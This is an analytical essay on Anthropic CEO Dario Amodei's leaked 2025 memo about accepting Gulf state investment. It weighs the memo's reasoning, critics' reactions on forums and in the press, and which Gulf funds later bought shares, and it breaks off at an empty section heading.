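According to Oladimeji's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (2025), Amodei posted the memo to Anthropic's staff on 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained it and quoted long passages in *Leaked Memo* (2025). Nobody has published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether the rest contains safeguards or qualifications. In the public passages, Amodei admits most of the drawbacks that critics later raised.

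### What Amodei wrote

Amodei's first argument was that without capital from the Middle East, which he estimated at "easily $100B or more", Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the companies with the most capable models. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion in its history. It was negotiating a round of up to $5 billion and was running out of investors who could invest larger amounts.

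Dario Amodei accepted that Gulf investment would enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

He wanted the investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that Gulf states would own shares without gaining a say in the company. He still opposed large data centers for training models in the region, arguing that governments could use control over the AI supply chain "to gain military dominance" or leverage over democratic countries. But he called selling Claude there a "pure positive", as long as Anthropic built no data centers in the region and enforced its rules on acceptable use.

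Amodei expected investors to ask for more. A fund that might also invest in later rounds would have "some soft power", he wrote, because Anthropic would hope for that money and find other requests a bit harder to resist. He worried that the company might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things". He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without such conditions, probably still many billions, and "then hold firm if they ask".

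Under the heading "Erosion of Standards", he explained why Anthropic had wanted the government to step in. Without a central authority to stop them, companies would gain an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East", which he called a "race to the bottom". He wrote that Anthropic had failed to prevent this "at the collective level", was now "stuck with it as an individual company", and had to make up some of the disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable".

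In another section, "Comms Headaches", Amodei predicted accusations of hypocrisy, which he blamed on a media that was always looking for hypocrisy and too stupid to understand the substance. He argued that it is consistent for a company to call for a rule that forbids everyone to do something, then reluctantly do it too if the rule fails and everyone else does it. He concluded that the decision had downsides but was "the right one overall", a phrase The American Bazaar also quoted.

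An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the company still wanted the frontier AI supply chain to be in America. The spokesperson added that AI could bring serious benefits to the Middle East and that Anthropic wanted to serve the region commercially within its usage policy.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

Amodei sounded more confident in public. Ten days after the memo, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz released a podcast interview with him (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Asked about much richer competitors, Amodei said that a company with $20 billion could basically compete with one with $100 billion, because Anthropic's staff were so good. He also thought Anthropic's data centers were growing on roughly the same scale as everyone else's.

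The two statements are compatible, since a company may be able to compete without more money but find it much harder. But Amodei had reason to sound confident when speaking to customers and investors, and to stress the need for money when writing to skeptical staff, so neither statement is a good measure of how much Anthropic needed Gulf investment.

The later funding rounds are better evidence. By May 2026 many investors, including large American firms, had bought into a $65 billion round. Anthropic could therefore probably have stayed at the frontier without Gulf funds, perhaps at a somewhat lower share price. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company's annualized revenue was about $4.5 billion. Big Technology put its likely loss for that year at about $3 billion.

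### Why treat shares and data centers differently?

A data center gives its host government powers that a small shareholding does not. The government can seize the building, cut off its electricity or insist on using the chips itself. If a company trains its best model there, spies who get inside may be able to copy the model. A fund that owns a few non-voting shares has a claim on future profits but can't order anyone to hand over a model.

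Anthropic had kept an investor at a distance in this way before. Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen enough warning signs about Sam Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares, although FTX was investing $500 million. This shows that a lab can take a very large investment without giving up formal control. It is weaker evidence about soft power, which an investor can have without a vote because the lab hopes for more money.

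Anthropic made a similar distinction between control and small holdings when it chose its customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, said that in September 2025 it had stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities from restricted regions such as China. This majority-ownership threshold fits with Amodei's view that a small Gulf stake is tolerable. Chhabra also called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up in AI, which is close to the memo's reasoning about the supply chain.

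The distinction is hard to maintain because money can buy chips. If a Gulf fund had invested $1 billion at the $150 billion valuation Anthropic was discussing in July 2025, it would have received about 0.67% of the company. Ignoring later dilution, that stake would be worth $10 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The government behind the fund could spend the profit on its own data centers.

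Strict export controls would stop this, but the Trump administration had just loosened them. According to Phenomenal World (2026), Saudi Arabia pledged up to $1 trillion of investment in the US and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 units. The Commerce Department later licensed it to buy up to 35,000. Amodei was therefore relying on the separation between money and the supply chain when it was least secure. The practical effect is probably small, though, because Gulf governments already had plenty of cash and American licenses were the main limit on how many chips they could buy.

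Selling Claude in the region raises a separate worry about how customers use it. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) found internet records suggesting that MGX and the Emirati technology company G42 had set up their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security chief, chairs both companies. The Intercept cites news reports and research linking him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. The records don't show what anyone did with Claude, but they make it hard to call such sales a "pure positive" without knowing how well Anthropic enforces its usage policy.

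### Can a company favor a ban and then do what it would forbid?

Whether the argument holds depends on why the company favors the ban. Suppose a fishing crew wants a quota because too many boats are emptying a lake. Without a quota, other boats will catch whatever fish the crew leaves behind, so it can keep fishing while campaigning for one without contradicting itself. But a crew that wants to ban fishing because it thinks killing fish is cruel would contradict itself by continuing to fish, since its objection applies to every fish it catches, whatever the other boats do.

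Amodei's argument about a race to the bottom is of the first kind. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to accept Gulf money. Each starts with 3 points on a made-up measure of how well things go by its own values. A company that accepts gains 1 point because it can train better models. Accepting also lowers the other company's score by 2 points, because the other falls behind and standards across the industry get worse.

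| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A accepts | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies do better if both refuse than if both accept. But whatever B does, A gains a point by accepting, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B refuses and 2 instead of 1 if B accepts. The same is true for B, so without a binding agreement, both accept and get 2 points each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

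A government could solve the problem with a 2-point fine for taking the money. Taking it would then leave a company 1 point worse off than refusing, whatever the other did, so both would refuse and get 3 points each. Company A therefore has a good reason to lobby for the fine and, without any change in its values, an equally good reason to take the money if the lobbying fails.

Anthropic had lobbied for something like the fine when it supported the Diffusion Rule. Its *Securing America's Compute Advantage* warned that without strong controls, companies might build their largest training centers overseas. It's less clear that this was always a priority. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that earlier in 2025 Amodei had said the rule was of "less immediate concern to me".

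However, the rule that failed was about chips and data centers. There seems to be no record of Anthropic asking the government to stop AI companies from selling shares to Gulf funds. Amodei was proposing to offset his rivals' advantage with something milder than what he had wanted to forbid, which makes the charge of inconsistency weaker still.

It also means his general principle permits more than he wanted. If a company may do whatever it failed to get banned, Anthropic could have built data centers in the Gulf too, since OpenAI was already planning one. Amodei's reason for not doing so must be the danger of handing over the supply chain. That danger is more like the cruelty in the fishing example, because each large training center gives a government some power whether or not other companies build there.

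The two-company example also leaves out Google and Meta, the richest competitors, which can pay for AI out of their own profits. Even if every startup had refused Gulf money, Anthropic would still have been much poorer than Google and Meta and tempted to take it, so the race to the bottom explains only part of the pressure on Anthropic.

Another simplification is that A's choice doesn't affect B's. Suppose B has already accepted, and A's refusal has a probability *q* of shaming B into giving up the money or persuading the government to act. A gets 2 points if it accepts. If it refuses, it gets 3 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*q*. Refusing is better only if *q* is above one half, though a smaller chance would be enough if the improvement lasted for many years. In July 2025 the chance was probably tiny. OpenAI had the president's support for its project in Abu Dhabi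 and was unlikely to abandon it just because Anthropic had turned down an investment.

Finally, the points are based on the assumption that extra money helps A do good. If A also thinks that enriching a dictatorship does more than 1 point of harm, it should refuse even if B accepts. The example shows that accepting can be consistent with wanting a ban, but someone who weighs the harms differently could also reasonably refuse.

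### Objections and replies

One objection is that a principle Anthropic follows only while its competitors do fails when it is needed. Companies tend to break a norm when doing so is very profitable, which is also when a careful company feels the most pressure to follow them. The least careful company then sets the standard for everyone, including Anthropic.

Amodei could reply that refusing alone may hurt Anthropic badly and change nothing. Sensible commitments are often conditional. Arms control treaties, for instance, usually let a country withdraw under conditions spelled out in advance. Anthropic, however, had not told the public which of its positions depended on what other companies did, and the public learned of this one from a leak. I think that reflects worse on the company's openness than on the decision itself.

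The same reasoning could also justify further steps. After selling shares, Anthropic might agree to a small data center for local customers, then a larger one, then one that trains models. At each stage it could point to a competitor that had gone further. "Less objectionable" is a relative standard, so it falls as competitors behave worse.

In Amodei's defense, he set a limit and gave a reason for it that doesn't depend on what other companies do. He can consistently accept a moderate downside and refuse a larger one. But the limit depends on his judgment that the danger of Gulf data centers outweighs their benefit to Anthropic. If he came to think the company would fall behind without them, he would see more benefit in them, and his argument about staying at the frontier would give him a reason to abandon the limit.

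The most serious problem with the memo's argument is that its reason for taking the money undermines its plan to resist pressure. An investor has soft power to the extent that the company can't replace its money. If a Gulf fund offered $1 billion of a $30 billion round, Anthropic could easily do without it. If the fund offered $10 billion of a $15 billion round, refusing a request could mean canceling the training of a new model. Amodei argued that Anthropic should approach the Gulf because staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money. The more accurate that is, the harder it would be for Anthropic to "hold firm" against an investor's requests.

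His frankness about the problem is some protection, because staff who have read the memo know what he promised and could object if he broke his word. He was also willing to raise less than the maximum, which is the right approach if the largest investments come with the most conditions. But the published passages contain no cap on how much of a round Gulf funds may buy, and no role for anyone outside management in deciding whether a request goes too far. Anthropic's later success in finding other investors did more to limit this soft power than anything in those passages.

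### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and a bad decision

Critics often conflate three charges against Anthropic that need different evidence. A company is inconsistent if its positions can't all be true or its principles can't all be followed at once. It is hypocritical if it doesn't sincerely hold the standards it announces, or if it excuses itself for things it condemns in others. It makes a bad decision if the harm outweighs the good, which it can do even if it is sincere and consistent.

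Whether Anthropic was inconsistent depends on what it said at different times. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo with a line about democracies from *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that essay doesn't discuss who may own shares. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company ruled out Gulf money on security and moral grounds and later backtracked. However, the only refusal on record is the private exclusion of Saudi buyers in 2024.

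Critics who accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy are questioning its motives. Tangermann, in *So Much for Ethical AI*, thinks Amodei ignored his conscience for money. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI look more like a cynical policy position than sincere concern for democracy.

The memo is decent evidence that Amodei was sincere. He repeated his opposition to Gulf data centers in a message meant only for staff, even though dropping it might have brought in more money. But staff were an audience too, and many had joined because of the company's principles. Anthropic's later public silence looks worse. The Intercept points out that in May 2026 the company published a policy paper on the need to stay ahead of authoritarian governments and didn't mention that one such government owned part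 of Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment.

Calling critics stupid also didn't answer their better objections. A person can understand the difference between selling shares and building data centers and still think a company shouldn't make a dictatorship richer.

Whether the decision was bad depends mainly on whether it is good for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Amodei's argument assumes that it is. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *When AI Builds Itself* described when that assumption makes sense. In the commenter's view, if AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, a company should stop racing, since stopping can't make things worse. If there is no danger, it should race. In between, it can justify racing if it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more about using them.

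The commenter thought Anthropic had good reasons to believe this about itself. But every lab has an interest in believing it, and a lab's character can change as it grows. If Gulf money made Anthropic even slightly less willing to put safety first, it would weaken the best reason for taking the money.

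## How did readers on the forums take the memo?

The leaked memo got much less attention on the two forums than in the technology press. Searches of both sites found no thread from July or August 2025 specifically about the memo. They may have missed quick takes (short, informal posts) and comments under weekly news roundups, so some members probably did react at the time. But there is little evidence that many forum members read the memo as a betrayal. The memo comes up mainly in two long attacks on Anthropic from later that year, by Remmelt Ellen and Mikhail Samin, and is not central to either.

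It's hard to conclude much from the silence. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same week, so people who follow AI policy had plenty else to discuss. The memo may not have surprised members who already distrusted Anthropic, and those who trusted the company could read Amodei's reasons in the article that broke the news.

### The press and the charge of hypocrisy

Journalists mostly compared Anthropic's actions with its earlier statements. Tangermann compared the memo with the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and summed up the company's new direction as "ethics be damned". The comparison is weak, because the constitution covers how a chatbot should answer people and doesn't address who may own shares. Kurko also described an ethical reversal, but called the company's dilemma "troubling, but potentially unavoidable".

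Other coverage paid less attention to hypocrisy. WIRED presented the plan as part of a wider scramble for capital, alongside OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data center project. The technology analyst Evans (2025) also called it "a race for capital" but added that Anthropic had earlier ruled out such money on human rights grounds. CNBC's sources had instead cited national security, and only as a reason for turning away Saudi buyers. The American Bazaar reported the memo with hardly any judgment and quoted Amodei: "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are".

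Ellen and Samin were more concerned with what Anthropic would do next than with whether it had been hypocritical, and they used the memo as evidence about its future conduct.

### Ellen and the "moderate accelerationists"

In a post on both forums around the start of September 2025, Ellen argued that the researchers who founded Anthropic had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, speeding up AI development while offering safety as the reason. In Ellen's view, Anthropic's commercial turn therefore came long before any Gulf money.

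Ellen, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, recounts that Amodei argued at OpenAI for scaling up the company's language models as fast as possible but holding back their release, so that careful people would have time to make them safe. OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, apparently against Amodei's wishes, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook began asking their employers for the resources to build similar models. Ellen thinks Anthropic repeated the mistake. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Ellen was particularly annoyed that the safety community had to learn of this from a journalist.

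Ellen also saw a pattern in the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was founded by people who worried about safety, with early support from others who shared that worry. DeepMind then came to depend on Google for money and computing power, OpenAI on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon. Distrust of each company helped to justify founding the next.

Ellen brings up the memo near the end, in a section on which dangers Anthropic chooses to talk about. Ellen quotes Amodei's admission about soft power but says little about it or about the enrichment of dictators. Ellen complains that Amodei worried about authoritarian governments in China and the Middle East while ignoring the danger of one in the United States. Anthropic was supplying Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis contractor that Ellen describes as a mass surveillance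 company. Warning about surveillance at home would have put that business at risk, while warning about China carried little risk for Anthropic.

Ellen was "not super confident" in this explanation and had warned readers that the post was a deliberate counterargument, not a balanced analysis. Later events count against the explanation. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company that raised concerns only when it had little to lose would have given in.

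Nobody discussed the Gulf money in the comments on the EA Forum version. The four comments were one from a reader about Amodei's views on state regulation, two replies from Ellen, and an automatic summary.

### Samin's use of the memo

Samin's post, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, followed in late 2025. He wrote it largely for Anthropic's employees, and it opens with questions for them to ask themselves and their managers. One is whether they think the leadership would keep its promises to them if that meant falling behind in the race.

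Samin discusses the memo in his section on governance. He begins with the same material as the journalists, including Amodei's prediction that people would accuse him of hypocrisy, but soon turns to incentives. He thinks people pay too much attention to Anthropic's formal structure, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. A company at the frontier will have to raise money again, he argues, so its leaders have a reason to please even investors with no formal power. Because those leaders also decide where to put data centers, how hard to lobby for export controls, and which governments may use the models, the need to raise money gives them a constant reason to work around whatever guardrails exist.

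Samin then quotes Amodei's passage on soft power as a partial admission of this. He doesn't accept the promise that follows, to "hold firm" if investors ask for more. He says Anthropic had already given in to an investor, Amazon, when it lobbied over a California AI safety bill. He concludes that Amodei either didn't realize what taking investment does to a company or was misleading people about it.

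Amodei probably did realize this, since he describes the mechanism clearly in the memo. Samin also leaves out the less dramatic possibility that Amodei understood the pressure, meant to resist it, and overestimated his ability to do so. But an honest, overconfident promise can turn out as badly as a dishonest one for anyone who decides to rely on Anthropic.

More speculatively, Samin adds that he had heard Anthropic supported the Biden administration's limits on chip exports because it didn't want OpenAI to get Saudi investment, and that safety was a pretext. He says he couldn't confirm this with multiple independent sources. The rule also doesn't fit that motive well, because it did nothing to stop a Saudi fund from buying shares in OpenAI. At most, it might have made such a deal less attractive to a fund that wanted data centers in return.

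In his heading, Samin writes only that Anthropic "pursued" investment from the UAE and Qatar. By then the company had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor, as Bloomberg reported on 3 September. Samin could have made more of the investment, but Amodei's description of the pressure was enough for his argument.

### The promises listed beside it

The memo is a small part of Samin's post, which is mostly about commitments he thinks Anthropic broke or quietly dropped. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

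Samin begins with an assurance that Amodei seems to have given in private. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that in a conversation in October 2022, Amodei seemed to say that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it was pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

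Nobody has produced a written promise, and some Anthropic employees told a LessWrong member that it had never been an explicit commitment. Samin quotes that member's six possible explanations: Amodei's listeners may have read too much into his words, or he may have explained himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words to reassure them, lied, or confused himself. Even Ellen was less sure than Samin that Anthropic had broken its word here. She allowed that its early releases might have stayed within the original commitment because none was a major advance on the state of the art.

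The evidence is better on Anthropic's severance agreements, some of which barred departing employees from criticizing the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the practice public in July 2024. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on the point. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie". Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Anthropic released people from these terms, but McCandlish's description of them was wrong in at least Nanda's case.

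Readers can check the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy against its published versions. In October 2023, Anthropic committed to defining the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. Version 2.0, released a year later, dropped this commitment, and neither the announcement nor the list of changes mentioned the removal. Anthropic acknowledged it only in the list of changes for version 2.1, where it was presented as new. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model to need stricter security, the company also narrowed the requirement to protect that model from theft by Anthropic employees.

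Samin also cites a public statement by Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy, that a proposed New York law posed a risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that spend more than $100 million on computing to train a model. Samin also reports things he learned privately about Anthropic's lobbying in Europe and Washington. He says he reviewed supporting documents in some of these cases, but he doesn't name his sources, so readers can't check much of what he reports.

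The Gulf money is an odd item among those in Samin's post, because it broke no known promise and Samin doesn't claim that it did. He uses the memo to explain why promises might fail, and presents the other items as examples of broken promises.

### What the replies disputed

A LessWrong commenter listed six of Samin's statements and complained that it was hard to tell which were based on evidence and which Samin had inferred because they seemed plausible to him. One was that Anthropic is now "basically just as focused on commercializing its products" as OpenAI. The commenter wrote that both companies sell products but might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power and executive attention they give to selling them. Another was that Clark "would have known" his statement was false, which is a claim about what was in Clark's mind.

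The commenter wanted a shorter post with a few claims that Samin could prove, so that everyone could agree that Anthropic had broken some clear and desirable standard. The commenter thought criticism like Samin's mostly created "a miasma of distrust between Anthropic and LessWrong". They admitted that asking for this level of proof makes criticism harder, and that the community had more often made the mistake of trusting Anthropic too easily. But they also thought that people outside the labs underestimate how many things lab leaders have to handle at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person can let some of them slip.

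None of the six disputed statements is about the memo. Samin's evidence for this part of his case is unusually solid because he quotes Amodei's own words. Still, the commenter's test is useful here, and there is no good answer to the question of which clear standard Anthropic violated by seeking Gulf money.

Lucie, a commenter who had spent hours discussing the post with Samin before he published it, disliked its structure but thought that he had good arguments and had gathered important data. A commenter on the EA Forum thought the list format worked well and wrote that "a lot of this stuff feels shady". Lucie then offered a simpler version of the case, in the only reply found that mentions the Gulf. Lucie considered seeking investment there one of several actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's mission, and assumed that employees had heard an internal explanation for each and found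 it convincing. But Lucie argued that they would probably be convinced whether their leaders were still pursuing the mission or were merely persuasive, and urged them to keep both possibilities in mind and plan what they would do if the leaders had abandoned the mission.

Samin said this was not his view and asked Lucie not to attribute it to him. Another commenter, who seems from the wording to work at Anthropic, preferred the spirit of Lucie's version to the original post but thought both possibilities were too neat. The commenter called coordinated deception "extremely implausible", partly because the company employs many of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest over such things. The commenter thought it much more likely that well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs about what would help the mission, or reported events in self-serving ways without feeling dishonest, and added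 that some harm might also come from ordinary confusion in a large organization. Samin agreed that this was closer to his own view.

That was about as close as the discussion came to defending the Gulf money. Searches found no post or comment by an identified Anthropic employee arguing that taking it was right, and no direct defense by anyone else. The memo remained the fullest case for the decision, inside or outside the company. Employees may have had little to gain from repeating its argument on a forum, particularly since Amodei had not meant the memo for the public.

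### How much should the memo change anyone's mind?

Samin asks employees to weigh all the evidence together and compare how likely they would be to see it under two hypotheses. The first is that the leadership cares more about winning the race than about catastrophic risk and has to hide this from its staff. The second is that Anthropic is being truthful with them. This is a Bayesian argument, in which each piece of evidence shifts the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of its likelihoods under them.

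Suppose an employee starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the leadership is untrustworthy, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that Samin has six pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the leadership is untrustworthy. If they are independent, the odds double six times, to 16 to 1, and the employee should now be about 94% sure. But if they all partly reflect the same cause and are worth only two independent pieces, the odds double twice, to 1 to 1, and the employee should be at 50%. (The numbers are made up.)

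An obvious common cause is that staying at the frontier became far more expensive, which would push an honest company and a dishonest one in much the same direction. Samin anticipates something like this. He argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning more about the world, their changes of mind should look like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. In his account, they nearly always move towards less caution.

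The argument works better for beliefs than for policies. A person who learns from evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their mind, but their policies can drift steadily in one direction if their circumstances do. Amodei cited circumstances as his reasons for approaching the Gulf, writing that Anthropic needed the money and that the government had failed to hold other companies back.

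However, the founders could foresee much of the drift. Ellen quotes Hao's book, in which someone who left OpenAI with Amodei explains that they had to hurry because their own research implied that the cost of training leading models would keep "going up and up and up". If they knew that in 2020, they could have guessed that they would one day face heavy pressure to raise money. Any promise they made to early backers and employees should have allowed for that pressure, or come with a warning that the promise might not last.

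The memo on its own is weak evidence of bad faith, since a sincere leader short of money might have written almost the same thing. It is better evidence for Samin's narrower point about incentives, because that point doesn't depend on Amodei's character. If an honest chief executive finds it harder to refuse a fund that might invest again, he could also find it harder to delay a profitable model or support a law that investors dislike. American investors create the same pressure, which may be why Ellen and Samin both wrote more about Amazon than about Qatar.

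Samin told the commenter who seemed to work at Anthropic that he hoped to lower people's trust in Amodei and Clark somewhat, and to increase the pressure for governance that would work even if the company's leaders couldn't be trusted. Someone who thinks well of both men could still want such governance, since Amodei had told his staff that resisting investors might get harder.

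## Which Gulf funds bought shares after the memo, and did Anthropic keep its limits?

Two Gulf state funds are known to have bought Anthropic shares after the memo: the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave either fund a say in the company or agreed to train models in the Gulf, the two things Amodei had most wanted to avoid. But the terms of the investments are mostly private, so outsiders can only partly check whether Anthropic kept to his limits.

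### The purchases

QIA was the first Gulf fund to buy shares after the memo. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after Amodei posted it, QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion Series F round. Anthropic named it as an investor alongside BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. *QIA Expands Stake in Claude Maker Anthropic via $65B Funding Round* (Abdelsalam, 2026) reports that QIA invested again in February and May 2026, bringing its total to three rounds in nine months.

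MGX co-led the February 2026 round with several other investors, The National (2026) reported. This was a more prominent role than QIA's, since a lead investor usually commits a large sum and helps negotiate the terms. MGX also joined the May round, and said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as more computing capacity, according to The National. (Interpretability is the study of how models arrive at their answers.) MGX bought more shares in the November public offering, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

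No Saudi state fund seems to have invested in Anthropic. In June 2026, Semafor listed the Gulf's stakes in the leading AI companies, and the only Saudi stake was in Elon Musk's xAI.

Neither QIA nor MGX appears to have published what it paid, but the size of each round sets a ceiling.

| Date | Gulf state buyers | Round | Most they can have bought in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | QIA | Series F, $13 billion | 7.1% of the company |
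| February 2026 | MGX, QIA | Series G, $30 billion | 7.9% between them |
| May 2026 | MGX, QIA | Series H, $65 billion | 5.2% between them, leaving out the cloud companies' $15 billion |
| November 2026 | MGX (no report on QIA) | Public offering, $93.5 billion | 6.2%, counting all promised shares |

These are upper bounds, and the real figures must be far lower because dozens of other investors took part. If QIA had bought all the available shares in its three rounds, it would have held about 17% of Anthropic at the listing, after dilution by later rounds.

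### How much does Abu Dhabi own?

MGX's profit gives a better idea of its stake. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg its Anthropic shares showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The stake was worth that gain plus whatever MGX paid for it, so MGX held more than about 206 million shares. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes two share counts from the final prospectus, 13.22 billion outstanding and about 18.14 billion with all the options and other promised shares. MGX therefore held more than about 1.6% of the company by the smaller count, or 1.1% by the larger.

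The Chinese news report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026) says MGX's $20 billion paper gain would make it one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic partners such as Amazon.

The gain is larger than the early reports would suggest. In February, MENA TECH wrote that MGX's contribution was unknown but that MGX had reportedly been willing to invest "hundreds of millions". Counting all promised shares, Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion after that round to about $1.76 trillion at the November close. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between, money invested in February had grown about fourfold at most, so even a $1 billion investment would have gained about $3 billion. MGX must have invested much more than the early reports suggested, or already owned shares it had bought at a lower price.

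The sources disagree about whether MGX held a stake in Anthropic before February 2026. EnterpriseAM's *MGX invests in Anthropic's latest funding round* dates MGX's first investment to that month, while Varghese writes that it already held a stake by then. MGX may have received shares earlier from Mubadala, one of its two founding partners. A company belonging to Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in the FTX sale of March 2024. This is speculation, and nobody seems to have reported what Mubadala did with those shares.

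Mubadala's shares could be the largest Gulf holding in Anthropic. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer Damac, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, or about sixty times what he paid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If Mubadala paid a similar price and Abu Dhabi still holds its shares, they are worth about $30 billion, more than the entire gain MGX reported. Much of Abu Dhabi's profit from Anthropic might then come from a purchase made before the memo.

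MGX may not be able to sell most of its shares for some time. Bercea reports that certain stockholders with more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares face limits on selling that can last until November 2027, and MGX's stake is above that threshold. QIA's gain doesn't seem to be public. QIA first invested in September 2025, at less than half of February's valuation, so that investment has probably grown the most in percentage terms.

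### Were the investments purely financial?

Amodei had wanted Gulf investors to own shares without gaining any control. There is no report of either fund getting a seat on Anthropic's board or the right to appoint a director. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board and the founders hold just over half of the votes for the remaining seats, so neither fund could elect a director by itself after the listing.

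A company can also give an investor special rights by contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights several unusual terms from the 33 documents that Anthropic attached to its filing. For instance, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped. The terms it highlights concern American companies and Anthropic's own leadership, not a Gulf fund. This makes a major special right for QIA or MGX less likely, but companies only have to file contracts that are important to the business, and a side letter promising an investor regular financial information might not count.

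So Anthropic appears to have kept to the memo's condition, at least on formal control. Co-leading a $30 billion round is slightly at odds with Amodei's phrase "narrowly scoped", but he was writing about what investors could demand, and an investor can hold a large stake without extra rights.

MGX's other investments also suggest that it wanted a share of the AI boom more than control of one company. It has invested in OpenAI at least six times, most recently co-leading a $122 billion round, and it joined a $20 billion round at xAI. Its investments in three direct competitors raise a question about confidentiality, because private companies often share plans and accounts with large investors. It is not publicly known what Anthropic shared with MGX.

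Amodei's promise to "hold firm" if investors asked for more is impossible to check, because neither fund has reported making such a request and Anthropic has not reported refusing one. However, both funds invested again in later rounds, which is the situation he was worried about.

### Data centers and chip exports

There is no public sign that Anthropic has agreed to build or rent data centers in the Gulf. Its main computing suppliers are all American. Bercea's summary of the prospectus lists commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $47.2 billion to Microsoft, plus up to $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX. Together these come to about $400 billion, less than half of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

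Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American companies, but all three run data centers in the Gulf, and one of them could in principle run Claude there for local customers. Amodei was mainly worried about large clusters that train new models, which would be harder to build without anyone noticing. If Anthropic were renting ordinary cloud capacity in Dubai or Doha, it would still be following the substance of his position, though critics could fairly call it a first step.

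Abu Dhabi does have an indirect financial interest in Anthropic's computing, because MGX owns shares in SpaceX. Varghese reports that MGX's directors noted how quickly SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing, and Anthropic is a very large customer of that business. MGX can therefore profit both from its Anthropic shares and from what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, although the size of its SpaceX stake isn't given. This does not break the limit in the memo, which was about giving a government physical power over the supply chain, because a small shareholder in SpaceX can't switch off its data centers.

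Anthropic does not seem to have softened its position towards China on chips. After QIA's first investment, Chhabra was still telling the Senate how much access to advanced chips mattered. Tokson, the law professor The Intercept interviewed, also mentioned the company's calls to limit chip exports to China and said he generally agreed with them.

It is less clear whether Anthropic still presses for strict conditions on data centers in the Gulf, as it did in early 2025. This would be a better test of Gulf influence, because Abu Dhabi has an obvious interest in buying more American chips and much less reason to care about sales to China. Even if Anthropic has become quieter, its investors may not be the reason. Months before QIA bought its first shares, the Trump administration had announced the end of the rule that Anthropic supported, so the company had less to defend.

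### The Intercept's case against Abu Dhabi's stake

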